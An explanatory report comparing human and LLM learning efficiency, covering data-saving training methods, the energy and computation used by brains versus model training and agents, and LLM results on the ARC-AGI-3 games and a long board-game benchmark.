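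Ensembling also helped a model that had already finished pretraining. Kim and colleagues took a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and trained eight copies on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Together the copies averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single copy trained in the standard way on the full 73 billion tokens. Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, much larger than the saving they found in pretraining from scratch. The result suggests that developers could teach pretrained models new skills with less data by changing how they train them.

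The largest reduction in pretraining data came with very heavy computation. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, trained 1.8-billion-parameter models on 100 million tokens, about 75 million words. They saved a copy of the model every two epochs and trained most copies to match both the text and the previous copy's predictions. They then used a weighted average of the copies to make the final predictions. After a total of 960 epochs, this matched the loss that a standard method would reach with 12.9 times as much text. The reduction depends on the measure, and averaged 16-fold on three sets of questions.

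The training processed about 75 times as many tokens as a single pass over 12.9 times as much text would have. Running the resulting system also takes a lot of compute, because every copy of the model in the average has to process each prompt. Mandal and colleagues' best system answered only 49% of a set of easy school science questions correctly after training on about as much language as a child hears.

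Byrnes objects to using such methods in a comparison with people. A person replaying a memory mostly stops attending to the world, so the replay takes time that could have gone to new experience. He would therefore count all 40 million of AlphaZero's games of chess-style self-play, even if the program could have learned the rules from 100 real games and imagined the rest. Counted that way, 960 passes over 100 million tokens amount to 96 billion tokens of experience, and most of the apparent saving in data disappears. But a developer who has run out of text is limited by the number of new tokens, and these methods do reduce how many are needed.

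### Synthetic documents and patterns

A model can also generate new training material from the text it already has. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this at a much larger scale, with a 3-billion-parameter model and up to a trillion training tokens. The method, described in more detail in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), first finds pairs of related documents in the collection. A second model of the same design learns to write one document of each pair from the other. It then writes new documents from the whole collection, and the developers mix these into the training text. This lets the model learn something from two articles about the same idea from different angles that it would not learn from either alone.

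The synthetic documents worked better than repeating the originals. They produced up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that the model would have got from 20 times as much distinct text. The final training runs were equally long, but finding the pairs, training the model that wrote the documents and generating them took extra computation.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) first trained models on grid patterns, which sped up their later language learning. Each example was a 12-by-12 grid of cells that changed step by step under a randomly generated rule. To predict the next grid, the model had to work out the rule from the earlier ones. Models with up to 3 billion parameters then trained on ordinary text and reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) 4% to 6% lower than without the grid training. This appeared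 to be a rare method that saved both data and computation.

A later test removed most of that advantage. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced a 5.4% gain with the original set-up. They then made the random starting values for the model's representation of each token much smaller. Both models improved, but the one without preparation improved more and caught up. With equal computation, preparation on grids or other synthetic patterns never gave a lower loss than training only on ordinary text. Even with only 100 million tokens of text, repeating the text worked better than adding synthetic patterns. The models also forgot what they had learned from the patterns once they began training on language.

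The method still helped when added as extra computation on top of 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens. A child's language input falls at the lower end of that range, so the kind of compact preparation a genome might supply could still matter for a child.

### Asking people fewer questions

Human judgements are another kind of training data, and a costly one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the LLM to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually collect all the choices before training the LLM this way, using answers written by the original model.

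In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the LLM and the reward model after every 64 human choices, so that new comparisons reflected what the LLM had learned. The reward model also estimated its own uncertainty, which they used to pick pairs of answers that would be informative to compare. With a Gemma model of 9 billion parameters, fewer than 20,000 choices gave the same performance as 200,000 under the usual method. Their online method generates sixteen candidate answers for each prompt where the usual one generates two, so part of the reduction in human effort comes from more computation.

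The Google DeepMind team also projects a thousandfold saving at a million choices, but that extrapolates well beyond the 200,000 prompts it used for training. The experiment also replaced people with a larger model trained on earlier human choices. Real people are less consistent and disagree with each other, so the tenfold figure still needs testing with human judges. If it holds, a pretrained model will need fewer human choices to learn what people prefer, but it will still need trillions of tokens of training beforehand.

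## The energy and computation used by brains and by models

Most methods that let a model learn from less text use more computation, and therefore more energy. Training Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took nearly 90,000 times as much energy as a brain uses in 20 years. The gap is much smaller after training, when a model answers a short question with about the energy a brain uses in a minute. The training gap is also much smaller when measured in arithmetic operations instead of energy, though the brain's count is uncertain by more than a factor of a hundred.

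### Twenty years of a brain and one training run

An adult brain needs about 400 kilocalories a day, or 20 watts, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. Twenty years contain about 175,000 hours, so the total by age 20 is:

20 W × 175,000 h = 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh)

Epoch AI estimated the electricity used to train Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The estimate starts from 246 million H100-hours, where one H100-hour is an Nvidia H100 chip running for an hour. Each chip draws up to 700 watts. Epoch multiplied by 2.03 to cover other hardware, such as network switches, and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion. It then took three-quarters of the result, because the average draw during training is below the peak:

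246 million h × 700 W × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

That is about 88,000 times the brain's 3.5 MWh. The number of H100-hours is the least certain input, because Epoch estimated it largely from xAI's public statements, which were often vague.

There seems to be no comparable estimate for a leading model released in 2026. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide that Epoch updated in July, still used Grok 4 as its example. Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training run at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the most of any known model, while Ostrovsky gives about 10²⁶ for recent leading models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models used less than that. At Grok 4's energy per operation, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 62 GWh, or 18,000 times the brain's total.

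Training the K2 flagship, a model from November 2026, took roughly 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, based on its published 23 billion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens, at six operations per active parameter per token. At Grok 4's energy per operation, the run would take about 1.5 GWh, some 400 times what a brain uses in 20 years. Including reinforcement learning and the generation of synthetic text would raise this estimate, and newer chips would lower it. K2 is much smaller than the leading models. The ratio of 88,000 therefore describes one very large run, and a developer can train a useful model with far less energy.

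### Answering a question

A 20-watt brain uses 0.33 watt-hours (Wh) in a minute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a June 2025 blog post that an average ChatGPT query uses "about 0.34 watt-hours" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He did not say how the figure was calculated, so it is unclear which equipment it covers.

Two months later, Google published *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers metered the machines that serve the Gemini app and found that the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh, as much energy as a brain uses in 43 seconds. They counted the AI chips, the processors and memory around them, idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and cooling. They left out training, outside networks and users' own devices. Counting only active AI chips, as many earlier studies did, would have given 0.10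 Wh. The median is a poor guide to long requests, which can use many times more.

Comparing a query with a minute of brain activity is fair only if a person could produce the answer in a minute. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review from Argonne National Laboratory, compares energy use per word instead. People speak at about 200 words a minute, which at 20 watts comes to 6 joules a word. Twelve LLMs running on current Nvidia chips used less than that per word. At that rate, a person who dictated a 300-word answer without pausing would use 1,800 joules, or 0.5 Wh. Someone who spent ten minutes writing it would use 3.3 Wh, about ten times Altman's figure for a query.

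Models that reason at length use much more energy. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to cover the same equipment. The central value was 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer and 4.7 Wh (range 1.1 to 34 Wh) for a reasoning answer. Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure come from one modelling study. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites 33.8 Wh for a GPT-5 prompt with high reasoning effort, 10,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output.

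An agent, which plans and carries out a task over many steps, uses even more computation. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents doing coding tasks use orders of magnitude more tokens than chat does. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analyzed eight weeks of logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each typed prompt set off about 12 calls to the model and used 2.9 million tokens. About 96% of the tokens were earlier context that the model reread at each step, and only about 0.4% were output.

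Hausfather estimated 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh. Hausfather had exact token counts but had to estimate the energy per token, which Anthropic doesn't publish. Much of the uncertainty is in the energy used to re-read stored context, which Hausfather assumed was a tenth of the energy used to process new text. Bahi's figure for an agent task is also 150 Wh, but it comes from the same logs, so it doesn't confirm the estimate.

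Some studies have metered the energy that agents use on local machines. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), twelve attempts at power-system tasks used 42 to 102 Wh each. The device drew an average of 25 to 34 watts, little more than a brain does, but it ran for hours. *AgentStop* (2026) measured a lower figure, about 3 Wh, for each failed attempt by a small model to fix a software bug.

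| Task | Energy | How long a 20-watt brain runs on it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, 2025 | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds | Elsworth and colleagues |
| Average ChatGPT query, 2025 | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute | Altman, quoted by Willison |
| Failed coding task, small local model | 3 Wh | 9 minutes | *AgentStop* |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes | Bahi |
| Long GPT-5 prompt, high reasoning | 33.8 Wh | 1.7 hours | *AgentDecarbonizer* |
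| Power-system task, local agent (median) | 79 Wh | 4 hours | *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* |
| One prompt to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours | The Climate Brink |
| One day of heavy coding-agent use | 3,000 Wh | 6 days | The Climate Brink |

Whether an agent uses less energy than a person's brain depends on how long the person would take to do the same work. If a 150 Wh prompt finishes a task that would take a programmer eight hours, it uses slightly less energy than the programmer's brain, which would use 160 Wh. If the task would take the programmer half an hour, the agent uses 15 times as much energy as the brain.

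### Altman's argument about raising a human

Altman has argued that it is unfair to compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer a question. At a summit in India in February 2026, he said that training a human takes 20 years and "all of the food you eat during that time before you get smart" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). He also counted the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He preferred to compare the energy that a trained model and a trained person each need to answer a question, and he thought AI had "probably" already caught up by that measure.

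The figures above support his claim for short answers, but for agents he could be right or wrong. He also raised the question of how many resources learning takes, and the answer depends on what one counts.

Food powers the whole body, which uses about 100 watts according to Olin-Ammentorp. Over 20 years that is 17.5 MWh, and Grok 4's training used 18,000 times as much. This is arguably a fairer comparison than the brain alone, because Epoch's 310 GWh covers a whole data centre, including its cooling. The chips alone used about 129 GWh, or 37,000 times the brain's 3.5 MWh. That brain figure assumes a constant 20 watts, which is too low for childhood. *Glucose metabolism impairment as a hallmark of progressive myoclonus epilepsies* reports that the brain's rate of glucose use reaches twice the adult level at age three or four and stays there until nine. Doubling the brain's power for six years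 adds about 1 MWh and lowers the ratio of the data centre's energy to the brain's from 88,000 to about 68,000.

A much wider estimate would include the energy used for heating, transport, schools and everything else that goes into an upbringing. Epoch's figures for national energy use imply about 81 MWh a year per American, or 1,600 MWh over 20 years. Training Grok 4 used about 190 times that 20-year total. This ratio compares electricity for the model with fuel for the person. Power stations turn only part of their fuel's energy into electricity, so measuring both in fuel would make the ratio two or three times higher.

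A wider count for the model would also include the experiments and abandoned models that came before its final training run. Ostrovsky reports that final runs account for less than a quarter of research and development computing at each of three AI companies, including OpenAI. If Grok 4's final run used a quarter of the energy that went into developing it, the total would be about 1,240 GWh.

Including human evolution changes the comparison. If each of 100 billion people used 100 watts for 20 years, together they used as much energy as 5.6 million Grok 4 runs. Everyone alive shares this ancestry, so the total can be divided among 8 billion people instead of being assigned to one, which would make humans look far less efficient than the model. Each person's share is about 220 MWh, and one Grok 4 run used 1,400 times that. Altman's 100 billion people also "learned how to, like, figure out science",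 and an LLM learns science from what they wrote down. Any energy counted toward a person for that history should therefore also be counted toward the model, so it can't explain the difference between them.

Dividing the training energy among users has a larger effect. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. If Grok 4 had as many, each user's share of its training energy would be 310 Wh. That is about as much as two prompts to a coding agent use, and less than a ten-thousandth of the 3.5 MWh that the user's own brain used by age 20. The share per user falls below 3.5 MWh at about 88,000 users. If the developer replaced the model every year, each of the billion users' shares would still be less than 1 Wh a day.

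Altman is therefore right that training a model can take little energy per user. But dividing that energy among more users doesn't reduce the total needed to learn. The brain is much more energy-efficient at learning under every accounting boundary that treats brains and models alike.

### How much computation a brain does

Energy use depends on the number of operations and the hardware, but only the number of operations is relevant to how efficient the learning method is. That number is easy to count for a model but hard to count for a brain.

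Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four kinds of estimate. The first is based on the computation needed to reproduce the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the same tasks. The second scales up from a part of the brain whose function computers can already imitate, such as the retina. The third uses the brain's energy budget and the physical minimum energy for erasing information to set an upper limit. The fourth is based on how much information the brain moves around.

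Carlsmith gave most weight to the first and found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second plausible. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, and saw a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. These figures estimate how much computation would suffice, given the right software. They don't describe what neurons do, and a better program might need less.

Olin-Ammentorp's review reaches a similar figure with a simpler count. The brain has 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, and an average neuron fires 0.7 times a second. Counting one operation each time a signal reaches a synapse gives 0.7 × 10¹⁴ to 7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. This treats a synapse as only a multiplier, which Olin-Ammentorp calls reductive.

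Twenty years is about 630 million seconds, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second will have performed about 6 × 10²³ operations by age 20. The table compares the three training runs with that total. The electricity figures for the first two runs are based on the assumption that they used as much energy per operation as Grok 4.

| Training run | Operations | Times the brain's operations | Electricity | Times the brain's energy |
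|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 flagship | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 | 1.5 GWh | 400 |
| Typical leading model | 10²⁶ | 160 | 62 GWh | 18,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 800 | 310 GWh | 88,000 |

On the central estimate, Grok 4's training took 800 times as many operations as a brain performs in 20 years, and each operation took about 110 times as much energy. Training the K2 flagship took only about four times as many operations as the brain performs, though K2 processed about 85,000 times as many tokens as a person takes in. The gap in operations is much smaller because the brain does far more computation per token, about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations (its 6 × 10²³ operations divided by Patel's 200 million tokens), against 1.4 × 10¹¹ for K2 in training. Much of the brain's computation is for seeing, moving and keeping the body running, so this figure doesn't measure how much it uses for language. Still, the comparison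 fits the finding that developers can train with less data by using more computation on it.

However, the source of the energy gap depends on where the brain falls in Carlsmith's range. If 10¹³ operations a second are enough, Grok 4's training run used about 80,000 times as many operations as the brain, which accounts for nearly the whole gap. If it takes 10¹⁷, the run used only eight times as many, and almost all of the gap comes from hardware. The energy ratio is much better known than its split between operations and hardware, and anyone who uses it to argue that LLMs learn 88,000 times less efficiently is assuming the low end of the range.

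### Why an operation costs a chip more

A brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts uses 20 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) per operation. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites the same figure for a chip adding two 32-bit numbers, and about 1.3 nanojoules, some 64,000 times more, for fetching them from memory. Grok 4's training averaged about 2,200 femtojoules per operation across the whole data centre. Training also involves multiplication, which takes more energy than addition, but arithmetic accounts for a small part of the energy used.

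Most of a model's parameters can't be stored next to the circuits that use them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of main memory, but its largest on-chip cache holds only 50 megabytes. A model with 10 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 10 gigabytes, so the chip has to stream nearly all the parameters from main memory for each step. If every operation in Grok 4's training had needed its own 1.3-nanojoule memory fetch, the run would have used nearly 600 times as much electricity as it did.

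Developers avoid most of that cost by batching, which means processing many pieces of text together so that each parameter fetched serves all of them. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token for a batch of size *b* as roughly:

(*mb* + *k*)/*b* = *m* + *k*/*b*

Here *k* is the energy to load the parameters once and *m* is the extra energy for each request. If *k* is 100 times *m*, each token takes 101*m* for a lone user, but only 2*m* per user when 100 users are served together. The low energy figures for chatbots depend on this sharing. A model that serves one person or controls one robot loses much of the saving, and larger batches make each user wait longer for the next token.

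A brain handles one stream of experience at a time. It does not need batching because each synapse stores its own strength and applies it when a signal arrives, without fetching it from elsewhere. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a brain's synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes this way, while the largest of 170 AI chips and systems in one survey holds 288 gigabytes.

Most of the brain is also inactive at any moment. An average neuron receives about 4,200 signals a second but fires only once every 1.4 seconds, and a synapse does little until a signal reaches it. An ordinary LLM multiplies by every parameter for every token. Mixture-of-experts models such as the K2 flagship are somewhat closer to the brain because they use only a small share of their parameters at a time. Neurons also save energy by signalling slowly, firing at most about a thousand times a second, while a chip runs through billions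 of cycles. *Making BREAD* adds that the brain packs its wiring into three dimensions and keeps most connections short. Communication still takes much of the brain's energy and space, as its large volume of white matter shows.

Engineers are narrowing the gap. Most of the 170 systems in the survey performed fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, the low end of Olin-Ammentorp's estimate for the brain, but some that use low-precision numbers came close to that level or passed it. According to The Climate Brink, Nvidia's latest B300 chips, at their lowest precision, use about a quarter of the energy per operation that an H100 does, and leading AI hardware doubles its energy efficiency about every two years. At that pace, closing a 110-fold gap would take about 14 years. Software can bring faster gains. Google cut the energy used by its median Gemini prompt 33-fold in the year to May 2025,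 through better models and fuller use of its machines as well as newer chips.

Some researchers are trying to copy the brain more directly with neuromorphic chips, which imitate how neurons signal and store information. Faiyaz Elahi Mullick, who works on such systems, said in the University of Virginia's *Could the Human Brain Hold the Key to Energy-Efficient AI?* that neuromorphic systems can't easily do some of what LLMs do, and that they need new software as well as new hardware. These systems are unlikely to replace LLMs soon.

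The brain's arrangement also has a disadvantage. Synapses stay where they grew, so what one person has learned can't be moved directly into another brain. A chip uses energy to move a model's parameters around, but the parameters are stored as digits, so a developer can copy them exactly to as many machines as users need.

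## Learning an unfamiliar game

An unfamiliar game shows how efficiently an already trained system learns something new. The main measure is action efficiency, counted in moves. In March 2026 the leading LLMs scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than a typical successful person on nearly every level. But it cost about $340 a game and almost certainly used far more energy than a human player's brain. LLMs have been slower to improve at a long board game that takes many hours of practice.

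### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small video games, in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player isn't told what the controls do or what counts as winning. A model gets a short prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Nothing changes on the screen until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

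The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine several rules. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers limited the value of prior knowledge by leaving out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only a basic grasp of objects, shapes, simple physics and the idea that some things pursue goals. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Beyond the first level, a program making a million random moves had to fail to win.

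ARC Prize tested candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt at a game, limited to 20 to 30 minutes, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize bases its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games on this rule, so the statement doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. All ten players finished the easiest game, while only two of 14 finished one of the hardest.

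The score for a level compares the number of moves a model makes, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

level score = (*h*/*a*)²

If the human baseline is 10 moves and the model takes 100, it scores (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. Squaring the ratio penalizes trial and error heavily, so a model that takes 20 moves, twice the human number, scores only 25%. In official tests, ARC Prize saves money by stopping a model once it has used five times the human number of moves, so the model in the first example would be stopped at 50 and score zero. Later levels carry more weight, and in a five-level game the fifth counts five times as much as the first. The overall score is the average across games.

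### Early scores and the human baseline

The best of four leading models scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The Decoder objected that the test did not measure people and machines on the same scale. The baseline was the performance of the second-best of ten first-time players, and a model got no extra credit for beating it. Most people would therefore have scored well below 100%.

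In April ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player among those who completed the level, and allowed a model to earn up to 115% on a level. It did so mainly because an exceptional human result might reflect a lucky guess. In one game, an early choice could put the shortest solution out of reach however well the player did afterwards. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point. Claude Opus 4.6, now the best of the launch models, had 0.50%. The strict baseline therefore explained very little of the early gap between people and models. The new baseline still leaves out everyone who failed the level, so a model that matches it does better than the average person who tried.

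The early models could read the grid well enough to play. A team at Duke University showed this by building a harness, the software that controls what a model sees, what it keeps and which tools it can use. They designed it for three public games, and ARC Prize then tested it on others. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another, the game that only two of 14 people had finished, the model scored 0% with or without it. A strategy designed by people could help a model on some new games, but it didn't give the model a general ability to learn new games.

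Scores rose quickly over the summer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Anthropic's Opus 5 reached 30.2%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Opus 5 also finished five public games that no model had beaten before. Anthropic did not explain the improvement, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* described targeted data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes.

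Practice on similar games could explain some of the gain. ARC Prize suspects this happened with its older puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the numbers in those puzzles to their usual colours, although the prompt had not mentioned colours. ARC-AGI-3's official scores come from hidden games that were deliberately made different from the public ones, so developers cannot train on the test itself. They could still generate thousands of other games and train on those. A model trained this way would need few moves in a new game partly because it had already played many others.

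### How GPT-6 Astra played

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September with two harnesses. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, passes the model's visible reply on to the next turn but discards its hidden reasoning, so the model has to write down anything it will need later. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own context-management features, which keep the hidden reasoning between moves and condense the conversation when it gets too long. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

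Much of the difference seems to come from memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 percentage points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. At that setting there was little or no hidden reasoning to keep, so the gain probably came mostly from a fuller record of the game. Where the model reached a solution in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and was 3.66 times as fast.

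The choice of harness also affects comparisons between models. News coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had used the standard harness. Sol scored 38.3% in OpenAI's own test, which kept its reasoning and condensed its context, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, replied that general settings open to every customer are acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. He rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. The standard harness is better for comparing companies on equal terms, but the adapter gives a fairer comparison with people, because people remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

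Astra's action efficiency was also better than the human standard. ARC Prize found that, in an adapter run that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer moves per level on average.

In the standard harness, Astra tracked a game in a compact notation that it made up as it played. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", listed changes to two coloured mechanisms in the order Astra would make them. Another note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. Notes like these work as a simple model of the game, which Astra could use to predict where a sequence of moves would lead before making any of them.

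Astra went further in a separate test where it could run code. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for guards that moved. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its software.

Before launch, ARC Prize expected people to stay ahead of AI on action efficiency, even once models could finish the games. It now says that Astra has surpassed people on this measure. Programs that search blindly still waste moves, but leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that the model is AGI.

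Several later models have done about as well. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. That page doesn't name the harness, but its score for GPT-6 matches the adapter result. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reported later scores for the standard harness. The table combines these scores with the earlier results.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | With the provider's context management |
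|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The test can no longer distinguish between the best models when they use their own context management, but it still can when they use the standard harness. ARC Prize plans a successor for early 2027 that will test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

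### The cost of a game

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for the 55 games ARC Prize uses for these tests, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished. Excluding those $5 payments, Astra cost about 27 times as much per attempt.

Astra finished almost every game, however, while people succeeded in 42% of their attempts at the public games. At that rate, people needed about 2.4 attempts per finished game, which brings the human cost to roughly $35 per finished game, including the bonus. Astra's cost was about ten times that. The private games are harder than the public ones, so the real ratio is probably somewhat lower.

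The human payment was mostly for people's time. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to run a 20-watt brain would cost only 0.067 cents a game, which makes Astra about half a million times as expensive. OpenAI's price also has to cover chips, buildings and staff, so this ratio doesn't compare energy use alone. But if electricity made up just 1% of the price, at the 20 cents a kilowatt-hour that ARC Prize assumes, Astra would have used 17 kilowatt-hours per game, about 5,000 times the roughly 0.0033 a brain uses.

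Thinking longer before each move sometimes reduced the total cost. In the standard harness, Astra cost $26,098 at maximum reasoning effort and $49,791 with none, and it also scored higher at maximum effort. This is probably because a model that reasons less makes more moves, and it has to process the game's state again for each one. Action efficiency and computational efficiency can therefore improve together, up to a point.

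Smaller systems may be able to play these games at much lower cost. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2026 competition with 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, Faisal reported. The competition strictly limits computation, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. At midyear, the team led with a small open-source LLM that played by writing and running code, ARC Prize said. Entrants can design their systems for this one benchmark, so the result is weak evidence that general intelligence can be cheap, but it suggests that much of Astra's cost comes from using a very large general model rather than from the difficulty of the games.

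### What people already know

A person who starts a new game brings years of experience with objects, space and other games. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much this experience helps. They made a simple game in which the player climbs ladders and avoids enemies, then redrew it to remove visual cues. Some versions hid what each object was, some hid which parts of the screen were objects, and some made things that behaved alike look different.

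When the game was redrawn to remove enough familiar visual cues, the time people took rose from about two minutes to over twenty, although the underlying task was the same. Hiding what particular objects meant slowed people down, but general expectations mattered more, such as that objects are important and that things that look alike behave alike. Disguising a ladder would not slow a program that never knew people climb ladders. Much of the human advantage over programs that learn a game from nothing therefore comes from prior knowledge rather than a faster way of learning.

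ARC-AGI-3 removes some of the help that players get from prior knowledge by avoiding familiar pictures and symbols. Its games still have distinct objects, shapes that move as one piece, and collisions, so human players can use their most general expectations about how objects behave. A score measures how well a player learns with that knowledge, regardless of what it took to acquire it.

Dubey and colleagues' result also weakens a common comparison between a child's few hours with a game and a program's millions of practice rounds. The program often starts from random settings and has to discover even that it controls the figure on the screen. A fairer comparison would start with a pretrained model, as ARC-AGI-3 does, or count everything the person learned before the game began. The first approach shows that an LLM can now learn a new game in few moves, but when all prior learning is counted,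 the LLM still needs far more training data and energy than the person.

### Learning within the context

An LLM learns a new game mainly through in-context learning, without any change to its weights. Its context may contain earlier screens, moves, results and the model's own notes. When the model chooses its next move, attention relates the current situation to this record. For example, if the record shows that pressing the third key made a blue bar longer, the model can predict that pressing it again will lengthen the bar further.

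In one simple form of this mechanism, an internal circuit uses repetition to predict the next token. If the text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, the circuit can find the first A and make B more probable. Olsson and colleagues saw such circuits form after a few billion tokens of training. Learning the rules of a game requires more abstract versions of the same ability. The model has to infer, for example, that the third key lengthens whichever bar it has selected, not just the blue one.

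Pretraining encourages this kind of learning without anyone having to program it in. Early parts of a document often contain clues to what comes later, such as the meaning of an invented word or the format of a table, and a model that quickly picks up these clues gets a lower loss. Over trillions of tokens, a slow procedure that adjusts the weights a little at a time can therefore produce a network that learns quickly from what is in front of it. So a model could be very data-inefficient in training and still need fewer moves than a person in a new game. Han and McClelland's models likewise learned the invented chess ranking much faster from the prompt than from fine-tuning.

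A model can lose what it learned in context when software condenses a long conversation. Saving notes outside the model avoids some of this loss. Zhao, Fountas and Wang (2026) tested this idea on chess openings in *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* Their system turned 72 tutorial videos into a kind of textbook that an LLM could consult without changing its weights.

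The system first wrote questions whose answers were in the videos but that the LLM got wrong. It then rewrote the relevant chapters, keeping a change only if the LLM answered more questions correctly with it. To answer a new question, the LLM read the table of contents and opened the chapters it needed. In games against the same model without the book, the model with the book came out of the opening in a stronger position 69% of the time. Performance also improved as the system processed more videos. A frozen model can therefore accumulate useful knowledge, but it has to reread its notes whenever it needs them, which adds computation to each use.

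### Practice at a longer game

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes a person minutes, whereas Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests whether models improve with practice at a board game that takes hours. In Earthborne Rangers, a player builds a deck of cards, explores a wilderness and completes missions. Epoch chose it because few people know the game, so models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies, and because it relies little on vision. Epoch uses the first five days of the story, which take an experienced person two to four hours to play.

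Each model plays that part ten times. It can read the rulebook but has to discover the 21 objectives. The first eight playthroughs are for learning, and its result is the better of the last two. The software condenses the conversation as it grows, and the model can keep notes in a separate folder. It has no other way to carry lessons from one playthrough to the next.

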